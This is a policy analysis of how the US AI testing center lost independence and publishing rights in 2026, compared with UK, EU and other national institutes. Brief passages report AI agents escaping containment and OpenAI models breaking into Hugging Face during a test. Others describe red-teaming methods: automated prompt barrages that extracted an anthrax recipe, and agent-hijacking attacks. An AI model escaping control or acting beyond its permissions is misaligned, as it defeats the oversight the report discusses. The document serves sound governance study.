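Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order that had given it a purpose. She had come from Biden's White House, so her departure was unsurprising. Press reports later that month described plans to dismiss probationary employees across NIST. These are recent hires, whom an agency can dismiss most easily, and the institute had many of them because it was only fifteen months old.

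Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with the company, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

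The first explanation reflects a reasonable concern, since a director who used to work for one of the companies might favour it, or appear to. But the usual remedy is to keep him out of that company's tests, and the administration did not object to such backgrounds consistently. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, remained the center's head of AI safety. Most people who can test a frontier model well have worked for a company that builds one. After April, any of them considering the director's job had to consider that they might lose it within a week because of a former employer.

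Chris Fall took over about a week after the news of Burns's removal. He had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, so the White House had less reason to distrust him. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported on 21 July that he had resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In June officials had halted the center's public reports and given little attention to its tests of Anthropic's Fable, but no public evidence connects Fall's resignation to either.

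Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been the center's acting director since then. The department set no date for appointing a permanent director, and it seems not to have appointed one by early December.

An acting director can sign agreements and approve guidance, so the work continues. But Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so he is now his own supervisor. A director who thought NIST was giving the center too few staff would normally complain to NIST's director, and Raman fills both roles. Much of a developer's testing relationship with the center also depends on unwritten understandings, which Raman's successor may not share.

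The center has also lost its best-known scientist. In September Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Overseeing OpenAI's safety would conflict with testing its models for the government. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reports that he called the move neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company, and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI "to an acceptable level".

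### The budget and the staff

Press accounts give different but compatible figures for the center's funding and how far it trails UK AISI. The Associated Press story *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which ABC News also ran, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer counts the same $10 million from Congress and adds a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies improve their technology. The center receives the loan over two years, so half of it belongs to 2026.

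| What the figure counts | US center | UK AISI's budget by comparison | Implied British budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly appropriation | $10 million | About 8 times as much | About $80 million |
| The appropriation and half of the loan | About $15 million | Almost 6 times as much | A little under $90 million |

Rounding and exchange rates could easily explain the remaining difference. Anyone quoting the ratio should say which American figure it is based on, because a legislator who hears "eight times" in one hearing and "six times" in the next may think the center's position has improved.

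The loan is less dependable than the appropriation. It runs out after two years, when the center's funding will drop back to $10 million unless Congress has provided more. If the center has to repay the loan from its own budget, the loan will have moved spending forward without adding to the total. The center could sensibly use the money to buy computing time or build a set of tests, but hiring permanent scientists with it would be risky.

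According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times the center's staff. Dividing the spending ratio by the staff ratio suggests that Britain also spends more per employee, though less than twice as much. Some of that money presumably pays for the computing needed for long agent tests and repeated attempts.

These comparisons leave out the specialists whom other agencies lend to the center through the TRAINS Taskforce. Transformer also reported in July, when Christiano still worked there, that the center was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Borrowed experts are useful for a particular test, but their own agencies can recall them. They are also little help with the routine work of maintaining software, reading transcripts and writing new tasks when the old ones become too easy.

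Several bills in Congress would raise the center's appropriation. Until one passes, the center has roughly the budget of a medium-sized research group. The White House gave it more tasks in 2025 without adding money.

### Reports that stopped and tests that continued

The 5 May 2026 announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI was gone from the Commerce Department's website by the following Monday. Its link later led to the center's own website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House responded to Reuters' questions. A month later, the Journal's sources said White House officials had told the center to take the announcement down. Officials were then working on the executive order on pre-release review and may not have wanted Commerce to appear to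 have settled the matter first.

The removal does not seem to have ended the agreements. In July, Financial Express still listed all three companies among those working with the center. But companies and journalists could no longer check an official page to see what the government had promised.

A more serious restriction came in June, about a week after Trump signed the order. Officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times article. The center would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

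The halt was less complete than most accounts suggest. In July the center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, preliminary results on Kimi K3, both Chinese models. Officials may have exempted foreign models, which the center has a specific mandate to assess, or approved these two reports individually. No public document gives the terms of the instruction. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research altogether.

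The stated reason for the halt also no longer applied after 3 August, when the White House announced that it had finished the framework the order required, but the reports did not resume. The order relies on a classified threshold for cyber capability, and an outsider who knew which models the government had designated could estimate that threshold from the center's published scores. That risk would justify withholding some cyber results for longer, but it is a poor reason to withhold an assessment of how often a model obeys instructions hidden in an email.

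The center continued to publish other work, including its October guidance on incidents involving AI agents. Six days after the news of Fall's resignation, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on unpublished data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The administration was evidently willing to let NIST measure AI in public, as long as the measurements did not involve the disputes over dangerous models.

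The center also continued testing, some of it important. After the June instruction, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the model's public launch and checked the classifier that Anthropic built to bring Fable back. A developer that dealt with the center only through its engineers might have noticed little change.

Everyone else lost a source of evidence, because the center, as a civilian agency, had been able to share its findings with the public and with other researchers, who could then criticise or reuse its methods. The center can also no longer correct the record when a developer such as Anthropic quotes its conclusions selectively.

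Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press, and no public answer seems to have followed. Their questions will soon be harder to ignore because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, whereas minority members usually depend on officials' willingness to reply. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports, data centers and the White House's ties to industry, so the center's silence will be one of many issues competing for their attention. A committee that does take it up could begin by requesting the June instruction, if a written copy exists.

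### Who directs the center

The center's director formally answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. The center has no legal independence from any of them, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department.

Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, to manage the center with him, according to a report in The Information that CNA summarised. Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The story comes from a senior Commerce official, who had a motive to say that the White House had been invited and had not intruded. If the account is accurate, four people could instruct Fall when he started work that month: NIST's director, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross.

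The June order then shifted influence towards Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had both argued that security should count for more in evaluating models. Some officials were upset and told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. They saw the halt in publication as another attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, came out the same week and gave the center's defenders more reason to worry. It is addressed to fifteen officials, including the Treasury secretary, the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal personnel office, but not the commerce secretary. The Journal noted that a section on AI threats mentions security officials and leaves out the center. The address list is weak evidence, since a memorandum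 for defence and intelligence agencies need not go to every department. But Biden's October 2024 memorandum on much the same subject had named the institute as industry's main point of contact.

The dispute went beyond Commerce and the security officials. David Sacks objected to an overzealous testing process, whoever ran it. OpenAI sided with the center. In June it called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and it discussed with officials the importance of preserving the center's power. OpenAI may well have valued the testers' work, which it had seen first-hand. It also had a commercial reason to prefer civilian scientists it knew to security agencies that might delay a launch. Either way, OpenAI's support puts the center in an awkward position, because the center has to tell one of its most prominent supporters about the faults in that company's models.

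In June, most of the people who decided what to do about Anthropic's models were from outside the center. Transformer lists seven officials who took part in the early discussions, including Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and the White House staff secretary. Fall was not among them, though he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

### The Super Intelligence Force

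On 4 October, five days after the accord with six AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). None of those named works for the Commerce Department.

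The Force's job is to keep the United States ahead in AI and to manage the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, Trump's announcement gave it no stated authority or oversight duties, and nothing released in the following days gave it a part in enforcing the accord. Clayton said it would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role (LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026)). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The members will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents.

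The review could help the center or make it irrelevant. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to finance as a model because regulators there worked with the industry to develop ways of measuring risk. Financial regulators have large technical staffs, so following their model would require an office much like the center, but larger. They also have legal powers over banks, and Trump has ruled out similar powers for AI. But the president has separately asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks, so two groups other than the center, which tests the models, are assessing those risks for him.

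Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief show that the administration treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion. He argued that this approach overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The presence of the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, whose agency enforces consumer-protection law, is some evidence against his argument. Most of those subjects had already been removed from the center's mandate in 2025, so the Force did not cause their removal.

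### Reporting to the White House

Eight days after Trump announced the Force, news emerged of a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that officials at the center had recently been "asked to informally report" to an unnamed White House office.

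These may be two descriptions of one arrangement, or the administration may have replaced a formal transfer with something looser. The difference matters to the staff because an official who transfers to the White House has a new employer and a new superior, while one who stays at NIST and reports informally to someone else has two superiors and no written rule for what to do when they disagree.

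The plan was out of date within weeks because the people in it changed. On 19 November the administration announced that Cairncross was leaving. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change as saying that Trump supported the dismissal because he thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Stephen Miller had already replaced Susie Wiles, the chief of staff to whom the Force was supposed to report.

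Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed Cairncross, but she cannot do the job even temporarily until the Senate confirms her. Clayton is therefore acting National Cyber Director as well, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If the October plan still stands, the center's senior officials now report partly to the head of the American intelligence agencies. A White House official gave MeriTalk a list of offices Clayton has worked with closely on AI and cybersecurity, which includes the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Pentagon but not Commerce or NIST.

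### Influence or independence

Some people see an opportunity in these arrangements because working near the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. The events of June support the first point, since Amazon's chief executive seems to have influenced the Fable decision more than the government's own testers did. A scientist working near Kratsios would at least have a chance to explain whether a reported flaw was serious before anyone signed an order. More money remains only a hope, since the center's allocation was still $10 million in November.

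Critics fear that officials could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Officials did mute the findings in June, when they ordered that the center's assessments no longer be made public. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but without public assessments there would probably be none even if someone had.

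Britain's experience suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders and still publish unwelcome findings. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025, as Transformer reports. Yet UK AISI still publishes results that embarrass developers, and in 2026 it published an account of its failure to contain an agent. Leung can take a finding to the prime minister without the prime minister's office deciding whether others can read it.

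The White House officials who want the center's advice also control what it says publicly, as they did before October. They removed Burns, had the May announcement taken down and halted the reports while the center was formally under Commerce, so the old line of command gave the staff very little protection. Moving three officials reduces the center's independence less than the critics suggest, because it already had so little. But a commerce secretary or NIST director who disagrees with the White House about a test result will find it harder to argue the point if the scientists who understand the result work for the White House.

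The center's staff can give their findings some protection without waiting for Congress. They can finish and date a written finding before discussing it with any political office, then send the same text to the developer, the agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce and the White House on the same day. Officials could still ignore the finding or refuse to publish it, but nobody could quietly soften its conclusion afterwards, because several organisations would already have the original.

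## How institutes in other countries have fared

Most of the governments that founded testing institutes in 2023 and 2024 have since changed their leader or their priorities, but none of the institutes discussed here has closed. Survival alone is therefore a poor measure of success. The American center survived but lost its permanent director and its right to publish most of its findings. Better measures are whether an institute kept its access to unreleased models, kept publishing, and could still get decision-makers' attention.

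### Britain's change of name

Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025, days after the AI summit in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks the institute would focus on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's research laboratory.

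The new remit dropped "bias" and "freedom of speech". Kyle told Parliament that his department handled them elsewhere, for example through a competition for ways to make AI fairer (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told The Independent that he was deeply concerned (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Security Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security "from the start" (Fortune, 2025), and Kyle said its work would not change. Hogarth and Kyle were mostly right about the testing, but the new remit was narrower than the institute's founding plan, which had included the effects of AI on society.

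The British institute kept its research on losing control of AI. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control". A security office could easily have dropped this subject, because an AI system can escape control without the involvement of a criminal or foreign enemy. Lutnick did not mention loss of control in his six tasks for the American center.

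Kyle also talked about growth in much the same terms as the Trump administration, and announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic opportunities on the same day. But he did not ask the institute to promote British companies or resist foreign regulation, so its testers could report a fault in a model without undermining another part of their mandate.

### Staff, money and computers

UK AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. These figures come from *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile carried by The Indian Express. Comparisons with the American budget imply that UK AISI spends $80 million to $90 million a year, so £360 million would last between five and six years.

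The 2026 Budget added £120 million for testing and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That would cover nearly two more years of spending at the same rate. The government also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported.

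The institute pays more than most of the civil service. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, still far less than a leading AI company pays. Its researchers can also use Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol. They need such computers mainly to run open-weight models and do their own research, because developers usually run their closed models themselves.

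The money pays for a permanent team that can keep attacking a model until its safeguards fail. The Indian Express describes a test in which a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, so the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A smaller institute might have stopped after a few hours of refusals and reported that the safeguards worked.

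### The institute and the prime minister

Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, has also been an AI adviser since August 2025, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and splitting her time between Downing Street and the institute (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber defence, which can turn findings about models into advice for hospitals or power companies.

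Like the American center, UK AISI has had several leaders. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to run AI policy in the institute's parent department, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Adam Beaumont became interim director, and by September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Rishi Sunak's government on AI. The institute kept publishing throughout. A change of director evidently does little harm when the government wants the work to continue and the previous director remains in the institute's chain of command.

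Access to Downing Street did not guarantee the prime minister's attention. When Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times comment quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. His interest grew over the autumn, and in late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said there was evidence the attackers had used AI.

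On 30 November Burnham quoted a briefing letter from UK AISI to a committee of MPs. The institute's scientists were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Part of the evidence was the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone. UK AISI had found that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

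Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

This is the clearest case of a testing institute influencing a head of government. Timing also helped a lot, since the same letter might have drawn much less attention in July.

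### Testing without a legal right to the model

UK AISI cannot demand a model, order a repair or stop a release. Keir Starmer's ministers promised comprehensive AI legislation, but neither Starmer nor Burnham had introduced any by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Backbench MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that month to ban superintelligent AI, but bills without government support rarely become law.

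Voluntary access worked well for UK AISI for three years. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the institute's published results had led other governments to ask for lessons (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give the institute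 Mythos 5.1, which it had supplied only to certain American organisations. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, de Zoete acknowledged this but pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. British officials had spent weeks negotiating with Washington and the developers to "retain access", as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan. He acknowledged that the arrangement might not last, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

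The British institute had a security mission, ample funding and access to the prime minister, but it still could not get the model. A British statute might not have helped much, because Parliament cannot easily compel an American company to export a model it does not sell in Britain.

### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union's AI Office belongs to the European Commission and helps enforce the AI Act, so it has powers that no other testing body described here possesses. The act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the right to do four things, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists by article:

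- require a developer to hand over documents and information (Article 91);
- evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92);
- order corrective measures, including withdrawing the model from the market (Article 93);
- impose fines (Article 101), which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office used the first of these powers within a month. On 29 August it sent formal requests about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models to developers it did not name. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said these developers included some of the most advanced. The office also sent requests to more than 30 other companies because they had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains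 that a developer can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply, and that the office can run its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient. As of early December, the office does not appear to have announced such an evaluation or a fine.

The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Pressure to help European business did weaken the act, but mostly in other areas. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the same package also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

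Officials can also soften a law by enforcing it leniently. A Commission official promised developers a "constructive dialogue", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). President Trump had just threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk non-profit, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

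Binding requests for information are a sensible way to begin, because an evaluator needs to know what a developer has already tested and because they are the least confrontational of the four powers. The office now has a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts who could help with an evaluation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. When a developer refuses to provide a model, the Commission will face the harder decision of whether to risk a trade dispute.

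The office probably could not have used its powers to get access to Mythos 5.1 either. The AI Act covers models that a company puts on the European market, and Anthropic had not offered this one there.

### Six other national institutes

| Country | Founding | Host body | Legal basis | Main work | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Guidance on evaluation; tests in Japanese | Memorandum with Anthropic, October 2025 |
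| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act | Safety research; tests of agents in Korean | The act took effect in January 2026 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Multilingual joint tests; methods for testing whole AI systems | Paper on testing systems rather than models, July 2026 |
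| Canada | Announced April 2024, opened November 2024 | Federal industry department | Government decision | Safety research; analysis of tests in Cantonese and Farsi | Renewed partnership with Britain, October 2026 |
| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the information technology ministry | Government decision | Research shared among universities and other partners | Still outside the international network in July 2026 |
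| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | Government decision | Testing and monitoring of advanced AI; advice to government | Agreement with UK AISI, May 2026 |

Canada's case is the most relevant to whether an institute can survive a change of priorities. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon said that Canada would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits. The institute had no statute, no special access to the prime minister and only about 10 million Canadian dollars a year. It nevertheless continued its work and kept the word "safety" in its name. By September 2026 Carney had signed an international call for control of frontier models, and the next month his government renewed its partnership with Britain. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* lists plans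 for common standards, staff exchanges and the sharing of sensitive reports through intelligence channels. A small institute can evidently survive a period of government indifference if nobody has a reason to attack it.

South Korea is the only country in the table whose legislature has provided for its institute in a statute. The institute survived the removal of President Yoon Suk Yeol in 2025, but this is weak evidence of the law's value because the law had not yet taken effect. The act also permits the science minister to operate such an institute but does not require it, so a hostile minister could probably close it without breaking the law.

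### The international network and its joint tests

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It listed the United States as a member but did not mention that the US government had dropped "safety" from its own center's name six months earlier.

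The network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. The next exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and safeguards in ten languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators found failures particular to Kiswahili, where models added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

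Nine members took part in the third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless requests combined with an agent-hijacking attack. People marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other models marked it separately.

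The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the previous exercise, which tested conversations, pass rates reached about 99%. The two exercises are not directly comparable. A low pass rate also does not always mean dangerous behaviour, because on some harmless tasks an agent failed if it could not use its tools properly. Differences between languages are even harder to interpret. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

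Of the two models used to mark the tests automatically, one disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. When they disagreed, the models were usually too lenient. In one case an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, and the models classified the request as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relies on a model to mark its tests should therefore have people check a sample in every language it reports on.

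In a separate strand, the British, Australian and EU bodies compared ways of testing agents' hacking skills. They ran two open models on public challenges and examined which test settings affected the results.

Members gained different experience from joint testing. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. A member can learn a lot from translating and marking tests, but may still be unable to run them on its own when its government has an urgent question.

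The United States did not take part in the third exercise, which the network published a month after Lutnick renamed the American center. No public document gives the reason. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise among any of the network's members, so joint testing seems to have stopped or continued privately.

Its members now work on common methods instead. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which builds on NIST's draft on benchmarks. American officials had stopped most of their center's reports in June. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the United States as a member. It also describes a Canadian paper in favour of publishing as much as possible about an evaluation, except details that would help an attacker or spoil the test.

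The American shift has done more damage to shared testing than to shared guidance. Britain has partly filled the gap with bilateral agreements. Its memorandum with Australia, for example, covers sharing information on frontier capabilities, joint research and possible staff exchanges, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Such agreements are quicker to negotiate and better suited to sharing secrets, but countries outside them, such as Kenya in this case, gain nothing.

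### Explanations for survival

A security mission probably makes an institute harder to close, because few ministers want to justify cancelling tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. Britain and the United States both adopted one, but only the American center lost the ability to speak publicly. The mission may have contributed to that loss, because it gave security agencies a reason to take over decisions and keep findings secret. Canada's institute survived without making security its main purpose.

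Funding is a better explanation of how much an institute can do than of why it exists. UK AISI can run long tests and repeat them, while Canada's institute can do far less. But ministers fund institutes they already value. Britain's extra £120 million followed a summer of alarming incidents, so it was partly a result of political support.

Closeness to the head of government had opposite effects in the UK and the US. Burnham asked UK AISI to publish its warning, while White House officials told the American center to stop publishing its assessments. The effect depends on whether the leader wants the public to see the findings, and an adviser who works close to the leader has only limited influence over that.

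In theory, legal powers protect an institute best, but they have the shortest record. The AI Office's powers took effect despite pressure from business and from Washington, and changing them would require public votes. By early December, however, the office had held those powers for only four months and had not yet used them against a developer that refused to cooperate.

These cases are not enough to tell the explanations apart. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, but there are only about a dozen institutes, and many of them are much alike. None has closed, so there is no failure to compare with the survivors. The features also tend to occur together, as in Britain, where the same ministers provided the money, the security mission and the access to Downing Street.

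Britain also differs from the United States in ways unrelated to how it set up its institute. Its only leading AI developer, Google DeepMind, has an American owner, so an embarrassing report seldom hurts a British company. No incoming British government has campaigned against the institute's work either. UK AISI has adapted well to three prime ministers who broadly wanted it to succeed. If a fourth cared more about pleasing the US government or the developers, no British law would stop ministers from ordering the institute to withhold its results.

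## Options for a firmer legal basis

American law would not stop such an order either. Congress has never formally authorised the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress could leave the center without that authorisation, write it into law as it is, move it, give it legal powers, or have it oversee private auditors. Bills written in 2026 would do most of these, sometimes several at once. One way to judge the options is to ask which of that year's events each would have changed: the removal of Collin Burns after four days as director, the halt in published assessments, the block on Anthropic's models, or the escape of OpenAI's models from an internal test.

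### Leaving it to the executive

Executive discretion let the center change its work quickly. It took on foreign models, renegotiated its agreements and began work on agents without waiting for a vote. A statute written in 2023 would probably have required work on authenticating AI-generated content and might not have mentioned agents at all. A statute also protects an office better against closure than against being ignored, and no one was trying to close the center. Transformer judged in July that it was not under threat but had been "sidelined".

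But everything on the list above happened at the executive branch's discretion. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind most of the House bills, told a hearing in January that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported establishing the center in law but wanted it to concentrate on standards. A statute makes a mandate harder to change, so people who agree that the center should be permanent still have reason to disagree about its purpose.

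### Codifying the center

Four senators, two from each party, introduced the first of the 2026 bills on 26 February. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would keep the center in NIST and make its mission to help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI. It would restore the center's work on authenticating content and a formal role for civil society, both of which the center lost in 2025. Civil society would take part through a consortium that the director must consult every quarter. The bill does not list testing agreements or classified tests among the center's functions.

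The Senate bill would also have let only the company and the center see material that the company marked as confidential. Read literally, this rule would have kept the material from political staff at the White House, and also from the weapons experts in the TRAINS Taskforce unless the company agreed to share it with them.

The second bill is closer to the center's present work. The House Science Committee took up a version of it in June, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), with the short title AI Security and Innovation Act. This version covers voluntary agreements, classified and unclassified tests, and assessments of foreign models, and it denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. It would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

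The third, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a 269-page House discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would enlarge the center, impose duties on developers and limit state law.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department, with no place in NIST specified |
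| Main work | Voluntary methods for assessing AI | Tests under voluntary agreements; support for standards | Tests, standards, and licensing of private auditors |
| Yearly funding authorised | No figure in the center's section | $20 million, 2027–2032 | $100 million, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Duties for developers | None | None | Published safety plans, incident reports, and audits |
| What the center may publish | Combined data that identify no company | Evaluations, if the director chooses | Summaries of audit findings |
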